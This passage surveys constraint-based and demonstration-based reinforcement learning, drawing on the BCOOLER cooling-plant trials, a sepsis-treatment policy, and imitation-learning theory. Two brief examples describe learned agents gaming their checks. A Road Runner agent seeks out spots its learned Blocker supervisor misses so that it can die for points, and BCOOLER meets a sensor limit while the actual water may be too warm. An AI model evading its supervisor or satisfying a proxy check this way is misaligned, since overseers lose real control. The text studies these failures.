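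*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) argues more generally that fixed penalties are the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements. One reason is that in some problems, as with policy D, no weight leads to the best permitted solution. Another reason, which matters more for the people in charge, is that the owner can see that the requirement has changed if somebody raises the cap on the shortfall from 5 to 6, whereas lowering a weight from 3 to 2 can pass for routine tuning. The paper accepts that penalties suit soft preferences, so the owner first has to say which of her wishes are requirements.

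A filter checks actions before they reach the equipment and discards those that would break a limit. A fallback controller takes over after something has gone wrong, or when the policy produces no acceptable action. On a plant, the obvious fallback is the rule-based controller. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues advise against explicitly relying on a fallback controller. If a system reacts slowly, the fallback may take over too late to undo the damage.

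The same authors also describe the budgeted Markov decision process, for owners who don't yet know where to set the cap. The program learns a policy that covers a range of caps, and the owner chooses a cap after seeing the results. The owner of the heating plant would see that a cap of 2 costs 100 euros a day, 3 costs 96, 5 costs 94 and 6 costs 90. If the tenant would accept 6 in return for a rebate of 2 euros a day, the owner should renegotiate. This method doesn't help when the limit is set by law or by the strength of a pipe.

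### BCOOLER's 83 constraints

DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane used several of these methods together in BCOOLER. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports trials at a university plant that cooled several buildings and at a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Mankowitz, who made the 2019 claim with two colleagues, also worked on BCOOLER, so the project illustrates the claim in detail but is not an independent test of it.

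Every five minutes, the program received 50 measurements and chose 12 settings, including water temperatures and the numbers of pumps and cooling towers in use. The reward was minus the energy the plant used in those five minutes. Comfort and safety appeared only in the constraints, so nobody had to find weights for them. Luo and colleagues say they had considered using weights but found it very hard to get specific penalty values from people.

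BCOOLER also dropped the discount factor and instead predicted average power use over a fixed period ahead, partly because facility managers find a fixed period easier to understand than discounting. A manager can judge whether fifteen minutes is long enough, but few could judge whether γ = 0.99 is suitable. However, a fifteen-minute prediction is too short to capture any benefit from overnight cooling.

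To protect the chillers, a constraint prevented them from switching on and off more than once every two hours. Deciding whether to turn one off therefore required looking further ahead than other decisions did, to be sure the remaining chillers could handle the load for that long. The team wrote rules for this decision instead of leaving it to the learned model, using knowledge of the equipment and past data.

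The team compiled 59 constraints on actions and 24 on observations (sensor readings) from earlier experience and many discussions with Trane and the facility managers. Some were simple bounds, but one upper limit on a temperature was a nested formula of six other quantities, some measured and some chosen by the manager and liable to change.

At each step, BCOOLER chose its settings as follows:

1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings, all of which satisfied the action constraints.
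2. For each combination, ten neural networks predicted the energy use and the highest or lowest value that each constrained reading would reach in the next fifteen minutes.
3. It discarded every combination that the networks predicted would break an observation constraint. To be cautious, it added a margin equal to the standard deviation of the ten predictions.
4. From the remaining combinations, it usually took the one with the lowest predicted energy use, again with an allowance for disagreement among the networks. In 5% of cases it explored, choosing at random with a preference for settings that looked promising but uncertain.
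5. If no combination was left, it handed control back to the rule-based controller.

Suppose the water must stay at or below 45 °F and the networks predict 44.6 °F on average. If the standard deviation is 0.3 °F, the cautious estimate is 44.9 °F and the program keeps the combination. If it is 0.6 °F, the estimate is 45.2 °F and the program discards the combination. The filter is stricter when the predictions are more uncertain. Exploratory actions must pass it too, which should reassure a technician who would be held responsible for an experiment.

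The rule-based controller ran each plant by default, and BCOOLER could act only after an operator flipped a switch. That controller took over again automatically if BCOOLER broke a constraint by more than the tolerated amount. Either DeepMind's team or Trane could also switch BCOOLER off if its recommendations made them uncomfortable, but only Trane could switch it back on.

### When the list was wrong

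The first list of constraints did not work as the experts expected, because the filtering sometimes left no permitted action. Sensible rules can produce this. Suppose one rule requires two chillers above a certain load, a second requires a pump for each chiller, and a third caps the water flow below what two pumps deliver. Nobody would notice the conflict until the load passed that level, perhaps on a hot afternoon. The team traced each real conflict to the constraints responsible and worked out with Trane which ones the plant needed.

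The team found other mistakes when it compared BCOOLER's decisions with those of the old controller. Several times the old controller had taken an action that BCOOLER would also have chosen if the constraints had allowed it. The experts had forbidden something the plant did routinely, and they relaxed the rule. Luo and colleagues also found that both controllers sometimes broke observation constraints because the limits were too tight.

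They say the difficulty is that a facility manager can easily judge whether a situation breaks a constraint but can hardly list every constraint beforehand. She can judge a situation by considering only what is in front of her, including circumstances that nobody has put into a formula. To write the list, she has to imagine every situation that a new program might create, including those that the old controller never produced. If the old rules always ran two pumps together, nobody ever had to decide whether running one pump alone was dangerous. The managers had also never needed to express their knowledge as inequalities.

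Even a correct inequality constrains a sensor reading, which may differ from the quantity the expert cares about. The sensors inside a chiller once read 2 °F higher than the sensor in the main supply pipe. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, because the main sensor would then show 45 °F, the permitted maximum. Luo and colleagues count this as a useful discovery, which it was if the main sensor was accurate. If the chiller's sensors were accurate instead, the water was 2 °F too warm even though BCOOLER had satisfied its constraint.

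After all the revisions, BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than the rule-based controller at one site and 13% less at the other, and it met the observation constraints about as often. The comparison was careful for a live plant. The two controllers alternated daily for three months, and the team compared only hours with similar weather and cooling load, excluding the two hours after each switch. The team had also tuned the rule-based controller beforehand, which made it harder to beat. However, the trials took place between the warm and cool seasons, and BCOOLER saved less on hot days with a high load, so the savings over a whole summer could be smaller.

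The trials do not show how much of the saving depended on the experts, because the team had no time to compare BCOOLER with and without each feature or the revised constraints. BCOOLER probably could not have run at all with a list of constraints that left it no permitted action. But this supports only the conclusion that experts had to repair constraints that experts had written, which is narrower than the 2019 claim.

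### Hazards in the treatment of sepsis

Physicians face the same problem with less agreement about the right limits. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Intensive-care teams treat it with fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but physicians disagree about the best doses. The traditional target for mean arterial pressure is above 65 mmHg, but *Artificial intelligence in health care* notes that a single target no longer seems appropriate.

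The AI Clinician is a policy that recommends doses of both treatments. Its developers trained it on hospital records with a reward for patient survival at 90 days. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) asked how often its recommendations would be plainly dangerous. Over several rounds, expert clinicians used the literature and whatever the records could show to define four hazards, two involving too little treatment and two involving too much.

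| Hazard | Patient's condition | Hazardous dose | How often clinicians gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low pressure left untreated | Mean pressure below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 53.7% |
| Too much vasopressor | Mean pressure above 95 mmHg | More than 0.65 µg/kg a minute | 2.5% |
| Fluid withheld | Mean pressure at most 55 and central venous pressure at most 5 mmHg | No fluid | 53.8% |
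| Too much fluid | Mean pressure at least 75, central venous pressure at least 15 mmHg, over 10 litres accumulated | More than 240 mL an hour | 37.4% |

The last column gives the share of decisions in that condition, and it is a reason to doubt that the definitions are complete. If they were, intensive-care doctors would have made a dangerous mistake in more than half of the decisions about patients with very low blood pressure. Festor and colleagues found that doctors left low pressure untreated more often when the patient was otherwise less ill, and suggest that the doctors may have tolerated it deliberately. The records also include some dying patients whose treatment doctors had withdrawn, and some patients with bleeding around the brain, who need a blood pressure that would be too high for anyone else. As with BCOOLER, experts wrote limits that experts did not follow in practice, and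 the limits may often have been at fault.

The team then retrained the policy with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision, a figure they found by trial and error. Clinicians had made a hazardous decision at 21,489 of the 984,269 decision points in the records. The original policy recommended one at 20,079 points, and the retrained policy at 18,929, about 6% fewer. The retrained policy did better on three of the four hazards, with no significant difference on the fourth.

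This is a modest change for an intervention aimed at decisions that the study calls "'obviously' dangerous". A filter could have prevented more of them, because a penalty only discourages them. Each hazard combines a dose with measurements already on the monitor or in the notes, so a program could check for it and withhold the recommendation without predicting anything. But a filter would also have blocked the high doses that some patients with brain haemorrhage need. Unless the clinicians can state such exceptions, a warning to the physician may be safer than a penalty or a filter.

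Festor and colleagues conclude that retraining improved safety without substantially harming performance, but the evidence about performance is thin. The estimated value of the policy fell from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for the clinicians, but some fall was inevitable because the new reward function deducts points for hazards. These figures come from old records, not from patients treated on the policy's advice. The study is better evidence that the clinicians' list is useful as a test. The list gave the team something specific to count, and the 2019 paper likewise recommends counting violations of each constraint separately. The list was far from complete, as its authors say. For instance, it did not cover giving large amounts of fluid to patients with heart failure.

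### Teaching a limit by blocking actions

If experts are better at recognising violations than at listing them, a program could learn from their judgements. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried this on Atari games in *Trial without Error*. A person watched the learner play in slow motion and blocked any action that would have been catastrophic. A safe action replaced each blocked one, and the learner received a penalty. The researchers then trained a second program, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and it took over the supervision permanently.

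In Pong and Space Invaders, the learner mastered the game without a single catastrophe. Learners that were heavily penalized for catastrophes but not blocked from causing them never entirely stopped. In Pong, the researchers traced this to forgetting: after a long period without catastrophes, the network lost what it had learned about them and had to make the mistake again.

The Blocker worked less well in Road Runner. The player is supposed to escape a coyote, but a learner can score more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the easy first level. The Blocker prevented this for 16 million frames. Then the learner found a spot at the top of the screen where the Blocker didn't recognise the danger, and went there to be caught. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the human labels and retrained the Blocker. This cut the death rate by a factor of 20, but the learner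 still died about once every 10,000 frames. When a learner gains from violating a constraint, it will, in effect, search for the cases that its supervisor's examples left out.

The labour is the larger obstacle. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

time = seconds per decision × decisions per attempted catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong, the watching time was 0.8 seconds per decision × 166 decisions per attempted catastrophe × 120 examples, or a little over four hours. It was this short because the untrained learner kept attempting catastrophes. A learner that already avoided most of them might attempt one in 100,000 decisions, and collecting the same 120 examples would then take 110 days. For a harder game, in which a learner might need 100 million frames to reach all the dangerous places, the estimate is at least a year.

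In a cooling plant, by contrast, decisions come five minutes apart, so a technician has plenty of time to think. But collecting 120 examples of attempted catastrophes would take 69 days, even if the program attempted them as often per decision as in Pong, and no owner would want a program that attempted something catastrophic twice a day. The researchers also chose only catastrophes that a person could avert at the last moment, which excludes mistakes such as switching off a chiller two hours too early.

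### Inferring limits from what experts avoid

A less laborious approach, called inverse constrained reinforcement learning, is to infer the constraints from recordings of experts at work. Liu and colleagues explain it with a grid on which an expert takes a detour from one corner to another. The program is given the aim of finding a short path, so it first plans the direct route. Because the expert never used the squares on that route, the program infers that they are forbidden. It plans a new route around them, compares it with the expert's, and repeats the process until the two match. For larger problems, *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes the inferred constraint as a classifier trained to distinguish the situations the program gets into from those the expert gets into.

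This approach is attractive because nobody has to put the rule into words. Liu and colleagues give the example of merging on a motorway, where the safe distance between cars depends on speed, traffic and weather. Most drivers keep a suitable distance but could not write down the formula for it.

Inferring constraints from an expert's behaviour depends on knowing what the expert was trying to achieve. If an engineer never runs the third chiller at night, she may be obeying a noise limit, or saving money in a way the assumed reward function omits. Different combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same behaviour, so most of these algorithms take the reward as given. If the owner has not yet settled the reward, the inferred constraints would compensate for errors in it.

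An expert may also avoid an action because she can't perform it. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human (2025)* studies competent people whose controls limit what they can demonstrate, so that a robot could do the task more efficiently than they show. A program that treated every action they left out as forbidden would limit the robot to what a person can do with a joystick. Learning from the old controller of a cooling plant would cause the same problem on a larger scale, because many of its settings never changed.

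Experts also do things that are unsafe by their own standards. In the sepsis records, doctors left very low blood pressure untreated more than half the time. A program that inferred constraints from those records would have no basis for forbidding this, although it was the first hazard on the clinicians' list. Someone would have to decide whether to rely on the list or the records, and neither fully describes the patient's circumstances.

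Practical evidence is still limited. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) notes that existing methods may need many demonstrations, and tests a more selective way of collecting them, using simulated vehicles and a real robot arm. Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out that existing algorithms gather data by acting in the environment, which is awkward when the goal is to learn which actions are dangerous. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) addresses the harder case in which no unsafe examples are available.

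For a plant like BCOOLER's, inferred constraints might be most useful as suggestions. A program could show the refrigeration engineer a situation that the old controller always avoided, and she could say whether it is dangerous or merely unusual. Luo and colleagues found that facility managers easily judge particular cases. She could reject a wrong inference in a few minutes, before it became a rule that nobody remembers making.

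## What expert demonstrations teach and what they leave out

Recordings of experts at work, called demonstrations, can also show a program what to do. For example, an engineer might run the cooling plant by hand for a week while a computer saves the readings and her settings every five minutes. Experts provide other kinds of data too, and a program can learn different things from each.

| Kind of data | In the cooling plant | Evidence about the expert's aims | Evidence about actions not taken |
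|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The engineer runs the plant by hand in order to teach | What she chose, without her reasons | None |
| Operating log | The plant's records under its usual controller | The priorities behind the old rules, mixed with habit | None, and a rigid controller leaves many actions untried |
| Intervention | The technician stops the program from switching off a chiller | He thought that action was worse than his own | One rejected action, but not its result, which he prevented |
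| Preference | The owner says which of two recorded days went better | Which result she prefers, but not by how much | The results of two courses of action, side by side |
| Written rule | "Keep the supply water at or below 45 °F" | A limit or an aim, in words | What the expert believes would happen, which may be wrong |

The last column matters a great deal to a program that is supposed to do better than the expert, though hardly at all to one that only copies. If the engineer chose 42 °F at noon, the recording shows the results of that setting but not whether 44 °F would have saved electricity or left the top floor too hot.

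### Copying and compounding error

The simplest way to use demonstrations is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy by supervised learning to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. It needs no reward function and no trials on the plant. But once the policy takes over, its own actions determine which situations it encounters. If it sets the water slightly too warm in the morning, the building may be hotter by the afternoon than it ever was in the engineer's recordings. The policy has no example to follow there, so it is more likely to make another mistake, a problem researchers call compounding error.

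Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classical bound, which two of them had proved earlier. Suppose a task has T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the clone departs from the expert's choice with average probability ε in the situations that the expert reaches. Then

cost of the clone ≤ cost of the expert + εT²

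With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the extra cost is at most 10, out of a possible 100. The bound grows with the square of T because in some tasks one mistake ruins every later step. If the clone makes all its mistakes at the first step, an average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps means a 10% chance of a mistake at that step. That mistake costs 100, so the expected cost is 10. If the mistakes are spread evenly, the later ones ruin fewer steps and the expected cost is about 4.9. With the same ε and 1,000 steps, the bound is 1,000, the maximum possible cost, so it guarantees nothing.

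More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. Ross and colleagues recorded a person steering a kart in a racing game, on a track with no barriers at the edges. A policy trained to imitate the person's steering fell off the track about as often no matter how many laps it had learned from, because most of the laps were very similar and did not show how to recover from a mistake.

### Asking the expert about the learner's own situations

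Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert does the task, and a program trains a clone on the recordings.
2. The clone does the task, and the program records the situations it gets into.
3. The expert says what she would have done in each of those situations.
4. The program adds her answers to all the earlier data and trains a new clone.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the team keeps the clone that does best in validation.

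For the best clone in the series, the bound becomes

cost of the clone ≤ cost of the expert + uTε + a constant

where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With the same numbers, uTε is 0.1 times u, compared with 10 for plain cloning. If the engineer can put any mistake right within a few steps, u is small. If a wrong action can wreck a compressor, u may be as large as T, and the term is 10 again.

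The comparison makes DAgger look slightly better than it is. Its ε is the error rate of the best single policy across all the situations that the successive clones reached, including some strange ones, which may be harder to keep down to 0.001. The theorem also assumes unlimited recordings in each round and a number of rounds that grows roughly with uT. In the racing game, however, about 1,000 decisions per round were enough for the kart to stop falling off the track after 15 rounds.

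On a real plant, step 2 means letting a partly trained policy control the equipment and make mistakes. DAgger can let the expert make some of the decisions during these runs, but the clone still makes the rest. Interventions provide similar data, showing what a person would do in situations the learner has reached, and they also stop the mistake.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning* (Islam, Das and colleagues, 2023) tested such corrections in a simulation in which five drones defend an airport against an intruding drone. The defending drones learned faster from corrections than from demonstrations, and correcting them took people less effort than controlling them all directly. The people were not experts in air defence, so the study supports teaching by correction but does not show what expertise adds.

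### How much the length of the task matters

For over a decade, the two bounds were a standard argument for keeping an expert available during training. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that plain cloning can do much better than εT² suggests. The paper analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is already common in practice. For each recorded step, the penalty is log(1/p), where p is the probability the clone gave to the expert's action. The penalty is 0.69 when p is 50% and 4.6 when p is 1%.

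With n recorded runs and N candidate policies, the clone's expected shortfall against the expert is, with high probability, at most a constant times

R × log N / n

where R is the largest total reward a run can earn. If each step can earn up to 1, R equals T, so the shortfall grows with T instead of T². This requires an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, and a set of candidates that includes the expert's policy. It also requires that N not grow with the length of the task, which is usually so when one network makes the decisions at every step.

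A simplified case shows why the square disappears. Suppose a bad candidate policy departs from the expert somewhere in at least 5% of runs. The chance that it matches the expert throughout 200 recorded runs is at most 0.95^200, or about 0.0035%. Even with 1,000 bad candidates, the chance that any of them matches all 200 runs is at most 3.5%. These limits don't depend on the number of steps in a run. A candidate that matches every recorded run therefore probably departs from the expert in fewer than 5% of runs. Each run with a departure adds at most T to the loss, so for T = 100 the expected loss is below 5. The older bound is still correct for a given ε, but ε alone omits information about the policy that complete runs provide.

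Foster and colleagues also prove that, under these conditions, no method that questions the expert during training can improve on cloning for every set of candidate policies. DAgger can still help in particular cases, and they construct one in which the expert's first move is very complicated but a wrong first move is easy to correct. DAgger learns the correction instead of the complicated move that a clone has to learn.

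In experiments with a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, the clone's shortfall as a share of the expert's reward did not grow as runs lengthened from 50 to 500 steps. But the experts were neural networks with the same architecture as the clones, so the expert's policy was always among those the clone could learn. Nobody can guarantee this when the expert is a human, such as a refrigeration engineer. If even the best policy the clone can learn makes some mistakes, the resulting loss can again grow with the square of the run's length. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) points out that neither a better algorithm nor more computation can remove this kind of error.

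The result also depends on the clone being able to match the expert exactly. It can do so when choosing the number of chillers, but a temperature setting will always be off by some fraction of a degree. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that in the worst case the resulting error grows exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even if small disturbances to the system die out by themselves, when the clone is a smooth, deterministic policy. On the system they built as a hard case, random inputs did better in the long run than any learned policy.

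This warning applies to worst cases, since Foster's walking figure also had continuous actions and showed no such growth. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning works if the expert's recordings cover a wide enough range of situations, so an engineer who keeps the plant perfectly steady may provide poor demonstrations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) also includes exploration during data collection as one of its two remedies.

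### Experts who see more than the program

The guarantees for cloning assume that the program receives all the information the expert acts on. But an engineer may act on information the program lacks, such as a pump's rattle or the weather forecast. Suppose she cools the building early whenever the forecast is hot, which is about half of all days, and the plant's morning readings look the same either way. The clone can learn only how often she cools early, so it does so on a random half of days and is wrong about half the time.

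*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) calls this an imitation gap and attributes it to policy averaging, in which the learner averages the expert's actions over situations it cannot tell apart. More recordings do not help, and neither does DAgger, because the engineer's answers would also depend on the forecast. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) gives the example of a person reaching around an obstacle that a robot can't see. The robot learns the detour and makes it even when nothing is in the way.

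An expert who already knows something also has no reason to show how to find it out. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) points out that such an expert never demonstrates exploration. The program might do well to check the outdoor temperature again at nine before deciding, but an engineer who has read the forecast never waits, so the demonstrations don't include this check.

The gap matters less when the program can work out what it cannot see. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) trained expert policies with full information about simulated robots, then trained other policies to copy them from limited observations. Copying became less competitive with ordinary reinforcement learning as the researchers added random noise to the robots' motors. An expert trained with extra noise was sometimes a better teacher, even though its training did not match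 the robot's actual task. The paper links this to smoother behaviour, which is easier to copy when the learner is unsure of the exact state. An engineer who ignores fine details might also be easier to copy, but this is a guess, because the experts in the study were programs.

A team can sometimes tell in advance whether copying will work. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives a test for whether the demonstrations and a diagram of which quantities affect which are enough for imitation. The diagram includes quantities that only the expert sees. If the test fails, the exact numbers in the recordings may still make imitation possible. A refrigeration engineer could help draw the diagram, and doing so might remind her to mention the forecast, which the team could then add to the program's inputs.

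### Experts who disagree

Even experts with the same information may act differently. Suppose one engineer sets the chilled water to 40 °F and another sets it to 46 °F while running the pumps faster. A clone that minimises squared error will learn to set 43 °F, which neither would choose. A clone that learns the probability of each setting may instead follow one engineer at 10:00 and the other at 10:05, switching between two sensible plans.

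Foster and colleagues analyse a similar case, in which a single expert chooses partly at random. Cloning then needs many more recordings. Halving the shortfall can take four times as many instead of twice as many, and the number needed for a given shortfall can grow with T² again. The increase depends on a variance that measures how much the expert's different choices affect the expected result. If both engineers' plans use the same energy, their disagreement adds few recordings. Disagreement could add far more in the treatment of sepsis, where physicians disagree about doses that may affect survival.

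A policy that perfectly copies several experts performs only as well as their mixture. A team could record which engineer was on shift and copy just one, but somebody would have to decide which engineer is best, and the recordings may not be enough to tell.

### Copying a correlate instead of a cause

A program may have all the information it needs and still learn the wrong rule. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a clone that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the clone learns to brake when the light is on. This rule predicts the recorded driver's braking well, but it fails on the road because the light stays off until the clone brakes.

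De Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the expert's previous action to the inputs in several simple control tasks and Atari games. Clones given this extra input predicted new examples of the expert's behaviour almost perfectly, but they either needed many more demonstrations to perform well or never did. The researchers also reprint results from an earlier study of simulated driving, which compared clones with and without information about the car's recent path.

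| | Recent path included | Recent path left out |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recorded driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The collision counts varied so much that they are weak evidence on their own, but the same clone did better on all three driving measures. A team that chose between these clones by testing them on recorded data would have picked the worse driver.

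*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) treats repeating the previous action as a widespread form of the problem. This could easily happen in a cooling plant. If the old controller makes 288 decisions a day and changes the number of chillers in only four of them, a policy that always repeats the last number agrees with the log 98.6% of the time but never switches a chiller on.

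Experts can help find the real causes. De Haan and colleagues train a network that can act with any of its inputs hidden, then ask the expert about the situations in which versions with different inputs hidden disagree most. This method needed far fewer questions than DAgger. If no expert is available, the program can try the versions and compare their rewards. *GABRIL* (2025) records where the expert looks and uses this to guide the clone's attention.

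Learning from preferences instead of demonstrations does not avoid the problem. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments on three robot tasks in which reward functions learned from people's comparisons also relied on the wrong features, even with many comparisons.

### BCOOLER's logs

The BCOOLER team had several months of operating logs from the rule-based controller. Luo and colleagues say these should in theory have been good data to learn from, like recordings of an expert. But BCOOLER's networks had to predict how much energy the plant would use under settings the controller might never have chosen, not copy the controller.

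The controller always responded to the same readings in the same way, and many of its settings never changed in the logs. BCOOLER's networks, trained on these data, often ignored the settings and predicted energy use from the readings alone. Their predictions for the logs were still accurate, because a setting that never changes cannot explain differences in energy use. These networks failed to learn the effects of settings that had hardly varied, which is a different error from that of De Haan's clone, which treated an effect as a cause.

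Logs also can't separate the effects of settings that always change together. Suppose a controller always runs one pump per chiller, and at a certain load the plant uses 200 kW with one of each and 340 kW with two of each. The second chiller might add all 140 kW, or it might add 110 kW and the second pump 30 kW. More logs from the same controller wouldn't show which is right, but an hour with one chiller and two pumps would.

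The usual measures of prediction error did not reveal the fault, so the team wrote tests based on what refrigeration experts knew. For each test, they took a recorded moment and changed one setting in the model's input, such as a chiller's 42 °F target by half a degree. They then compared the predicted change in energy use with the expected one. The experts knew, for example, that running too many chillers at low load wastes energy. Past data confirmed that two chillers used more power than one at a load of 200 tons (a unit of cooling) but less at 800 tons. The team collected a few dozen such relationships, and a new model's average result on the tests became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy it.

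The team then cut the networks' input observations from 176 to 50, accepting a higher prediction error in some cases so that the networks would respond to the settings. This helped, but the networks still did not learn how the number of condenser-water pumps, which serve the cooling towers, affected energy use. The team eventually trained them only on data from the time BCOOLER was in control, including its exploratory actions. Giving up the old controller's logs, which held about ten times as much data, was a sacrifice because BCOOLER produced only about 300 records a day and the facility manager expected it to match the old controller within weeks.

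Luo and colleagues suggest that correlations in the logs kept the networks from isolating the effect of the pumps. This is a hypothesis, because the trials were too short to compare versions with and without the logs.

Changes in the plant are another possible explanation. Equipment and sensors drift, and the software that carried out BCOOLER's commands changed several times during the trials, so the older logs may have been partly out of date. The team's explanation is more plausible, though both could be true, because outdated data would more likely make the predictions wrong than make them insensitive to the pumps.

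The experts seem to have helped BCOOLER's networks more by stating these relationships than through the logs of the controller that used their rules. A demonstration made for teaching could have supplied some of the missing data. For example, an engineer could have run an extra pump for an afternoon and recorded the result. She would ordinarily have no reason to do this, because it wastes electricity.

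## How a warm start speeds learning, and where it fails

Reinforcement learning can start from a policy copied from an expert and try to improve on it. Such a warm start can use demonstrations, operating logs or an older policy.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues propose two measures that apply here. Warm-start performance is the return of the first policy trained on existing data, before that policy has controlled anything:

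J_start = R(Train(D))

Here D is the data from the previous controller, Train is the learning algorithm and R is the return. Data efficiency is the smallest amount of data from which the algorithm produces a policy above a chosen threshold:

J_eff = min |D| such that R(Train(D)) > R_min

The first measure indicates how the plant will run on the first day, which often determines whether an owner grants access. The second indicates how long she will wait for a useful policy.

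A method can perform well at the start and poorly in the end, or the reverse. Suppose a cooling plant uses 100 MWh a month under its old controller and the owner wants to cut that to 92. A clone of the controller might start at 101, which is a safe first day, but more recordings of the same controller only make the clone more like it and will never bring it to 92. A program that learns from scratch might start at 150 and reach 92 after a year.

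Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) report a real case of the first kind in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. They trained clones to flip an object in a pan, and the success rate was 47% with 20 demonstrations and 46% with 200.

Neither measure covers the time between the first day and the threshold, when a policy that started well may get much worse. They also leave out the hours experts spend.

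### Twenty choices in a row

Warm starts help most when reward is rare. Suppose a program must make 20 choices between two options and earns a reward only if all 20 are right. Choosing at random succeeds about once in 2^20 tries, or roughly once in a million. Until the first success, every try earns the same zero reward, so the program learns nothing from its failures.

Now suppose a guide that knows the task makes the first 19 choices and the program makes only the last. Guessing at random, the program needs two tries on average. Then the guide makes 18 choices, and the program guesses the 19th and repeats what it has learned for the 20th, which again takes two tries on average. After 20 such stages the program can do the whole task, and the expected total is 40 tries.

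This assumes that the program keeps each step it has learned. If it carries out each learned step correctly only 90% of the time, the expected total rises to about 130 tries, and the finished policy completes the task in 12% of runs.

A guide can help even if it is far from perfect. If it gets each choice right 90% of the time, it completes the task alone in 12% of runs. Many tries fail because of the guide's mistakes, so the search again takes about 130 tries, but the program ends up succeeding every time. A guide that always gets the seventh choice wrong is a more serious problem. No try can succeed while the guide makes that choice, so the program has to take over after the sixth and guess 14 choices at once, which takes about 16,000 tries.

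Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into an algorithm:

1. A guide policy controls the first h steps of each run.
2. The learner controls the remaining steps and trains on the results.
3. When the two together perform well enough, h gets smaller.
4. The process repeats until the learner controls the whole run.

The guide could be a clone of an expert or a hand-written program, such as the rule-based controller of a cooling plant. RBC Borealis describes an older scheme in which the learning program instead copies the demonstrator at each step with a probability that falls over time.

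Uchendu and colleagues' theory requires the guide to reach the right situations, but not to act correctly once there. If the best policy visits a situation at a given step, the guide must visit it at that step at least 1/C times as often. The 90% guide in the example is still on track at the 20th choice in 13.5% of runs, so C is about 7.4. For the guide that always fails at the seventh choice, C is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds.

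For a simplified version of the algorithm, in problems with a limited number of states, the shortfall against the best policy is then at most a constant times

C · H^(5/2) · S^(1/2) · A / T^(1/2)

where H is the number of steps in the task, S the number of states, A the number of actions and T the amount of experience. Doubling the length of the task multiplies the experience needed for the same shortfall by 32, if nothing else changes. For random guessing in the example above, going from 20 choices to 40 multiplies it by about a million.

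The experiments were all in simulation. In one, a robot arm had to lift any object from a table, with up to 100,000 steps of practice after the demonstrations.

| Demonstrations | Copying alone | Reinforcement learning with demonstrations in memory | The same, with a guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19% | 0% | 91% |
| 200 | 23% | 92% | 92% |
| 2,000 | 40% | 92% | 93% |
| 20,000 | 92% | 93% | 95% |

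The guide helped a lot with 20 demonstrations but made almost no difference with 200 or more. When the arm had to lift one particular object, however, the guide helped with every data set size. With 2,000 demonstrations, for example, it raised success from 15% to 52%.

Handing control to the learner at a random step worked about as well in the end as moving the handover gradually backwards. This suggests that the benefit comes mainly from reaching useful situations, which the theory requires, and less from the order in which the learner meets them.

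A guide can also make learning worse. In a simulated task of opening a door with a robotic hand, a strong existing method scored 50.2 with the full data set and 28.5 when the researchers added a guide, although the scores with the guide varied widely between runs. Uchendu and colleagues warn that a guide trained to stand still in a maze would hold the learner back until the handover was complete.

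### Training on the expert's moves and on its own

A program can also keep the demonstrations and go on learning from them, instead of letting a guide act. *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) tested an early and influential version, DQfD, on Atari games. Hester and Dulac-Arnold both worked on DQfD before co-writing the 2019 paper, which cites it as an example of what demonstrations can do. DQfD is therefore the nearest thing to experimental support for the paper's claim about demonstrations.

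DQfD learns Q-values, where Q(s, a) is an estimate of the return from taking action a in situation s and acting well afterwards. After each step, the program moves the Q-value of the action it took towards the reward plus the discounted highest Q-value in the next situation.

This update is unreliable when the network learns only from demonstrations. If the engineer always chose 42 °F, the network's value for 50 °F depends arbitrarily on how training began. If that value is high, the update overestimates the value of the whole situation and passes the error back to earlier situations.

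DQfD counters this with a margin loss:

loss = max over a of [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, a_E)

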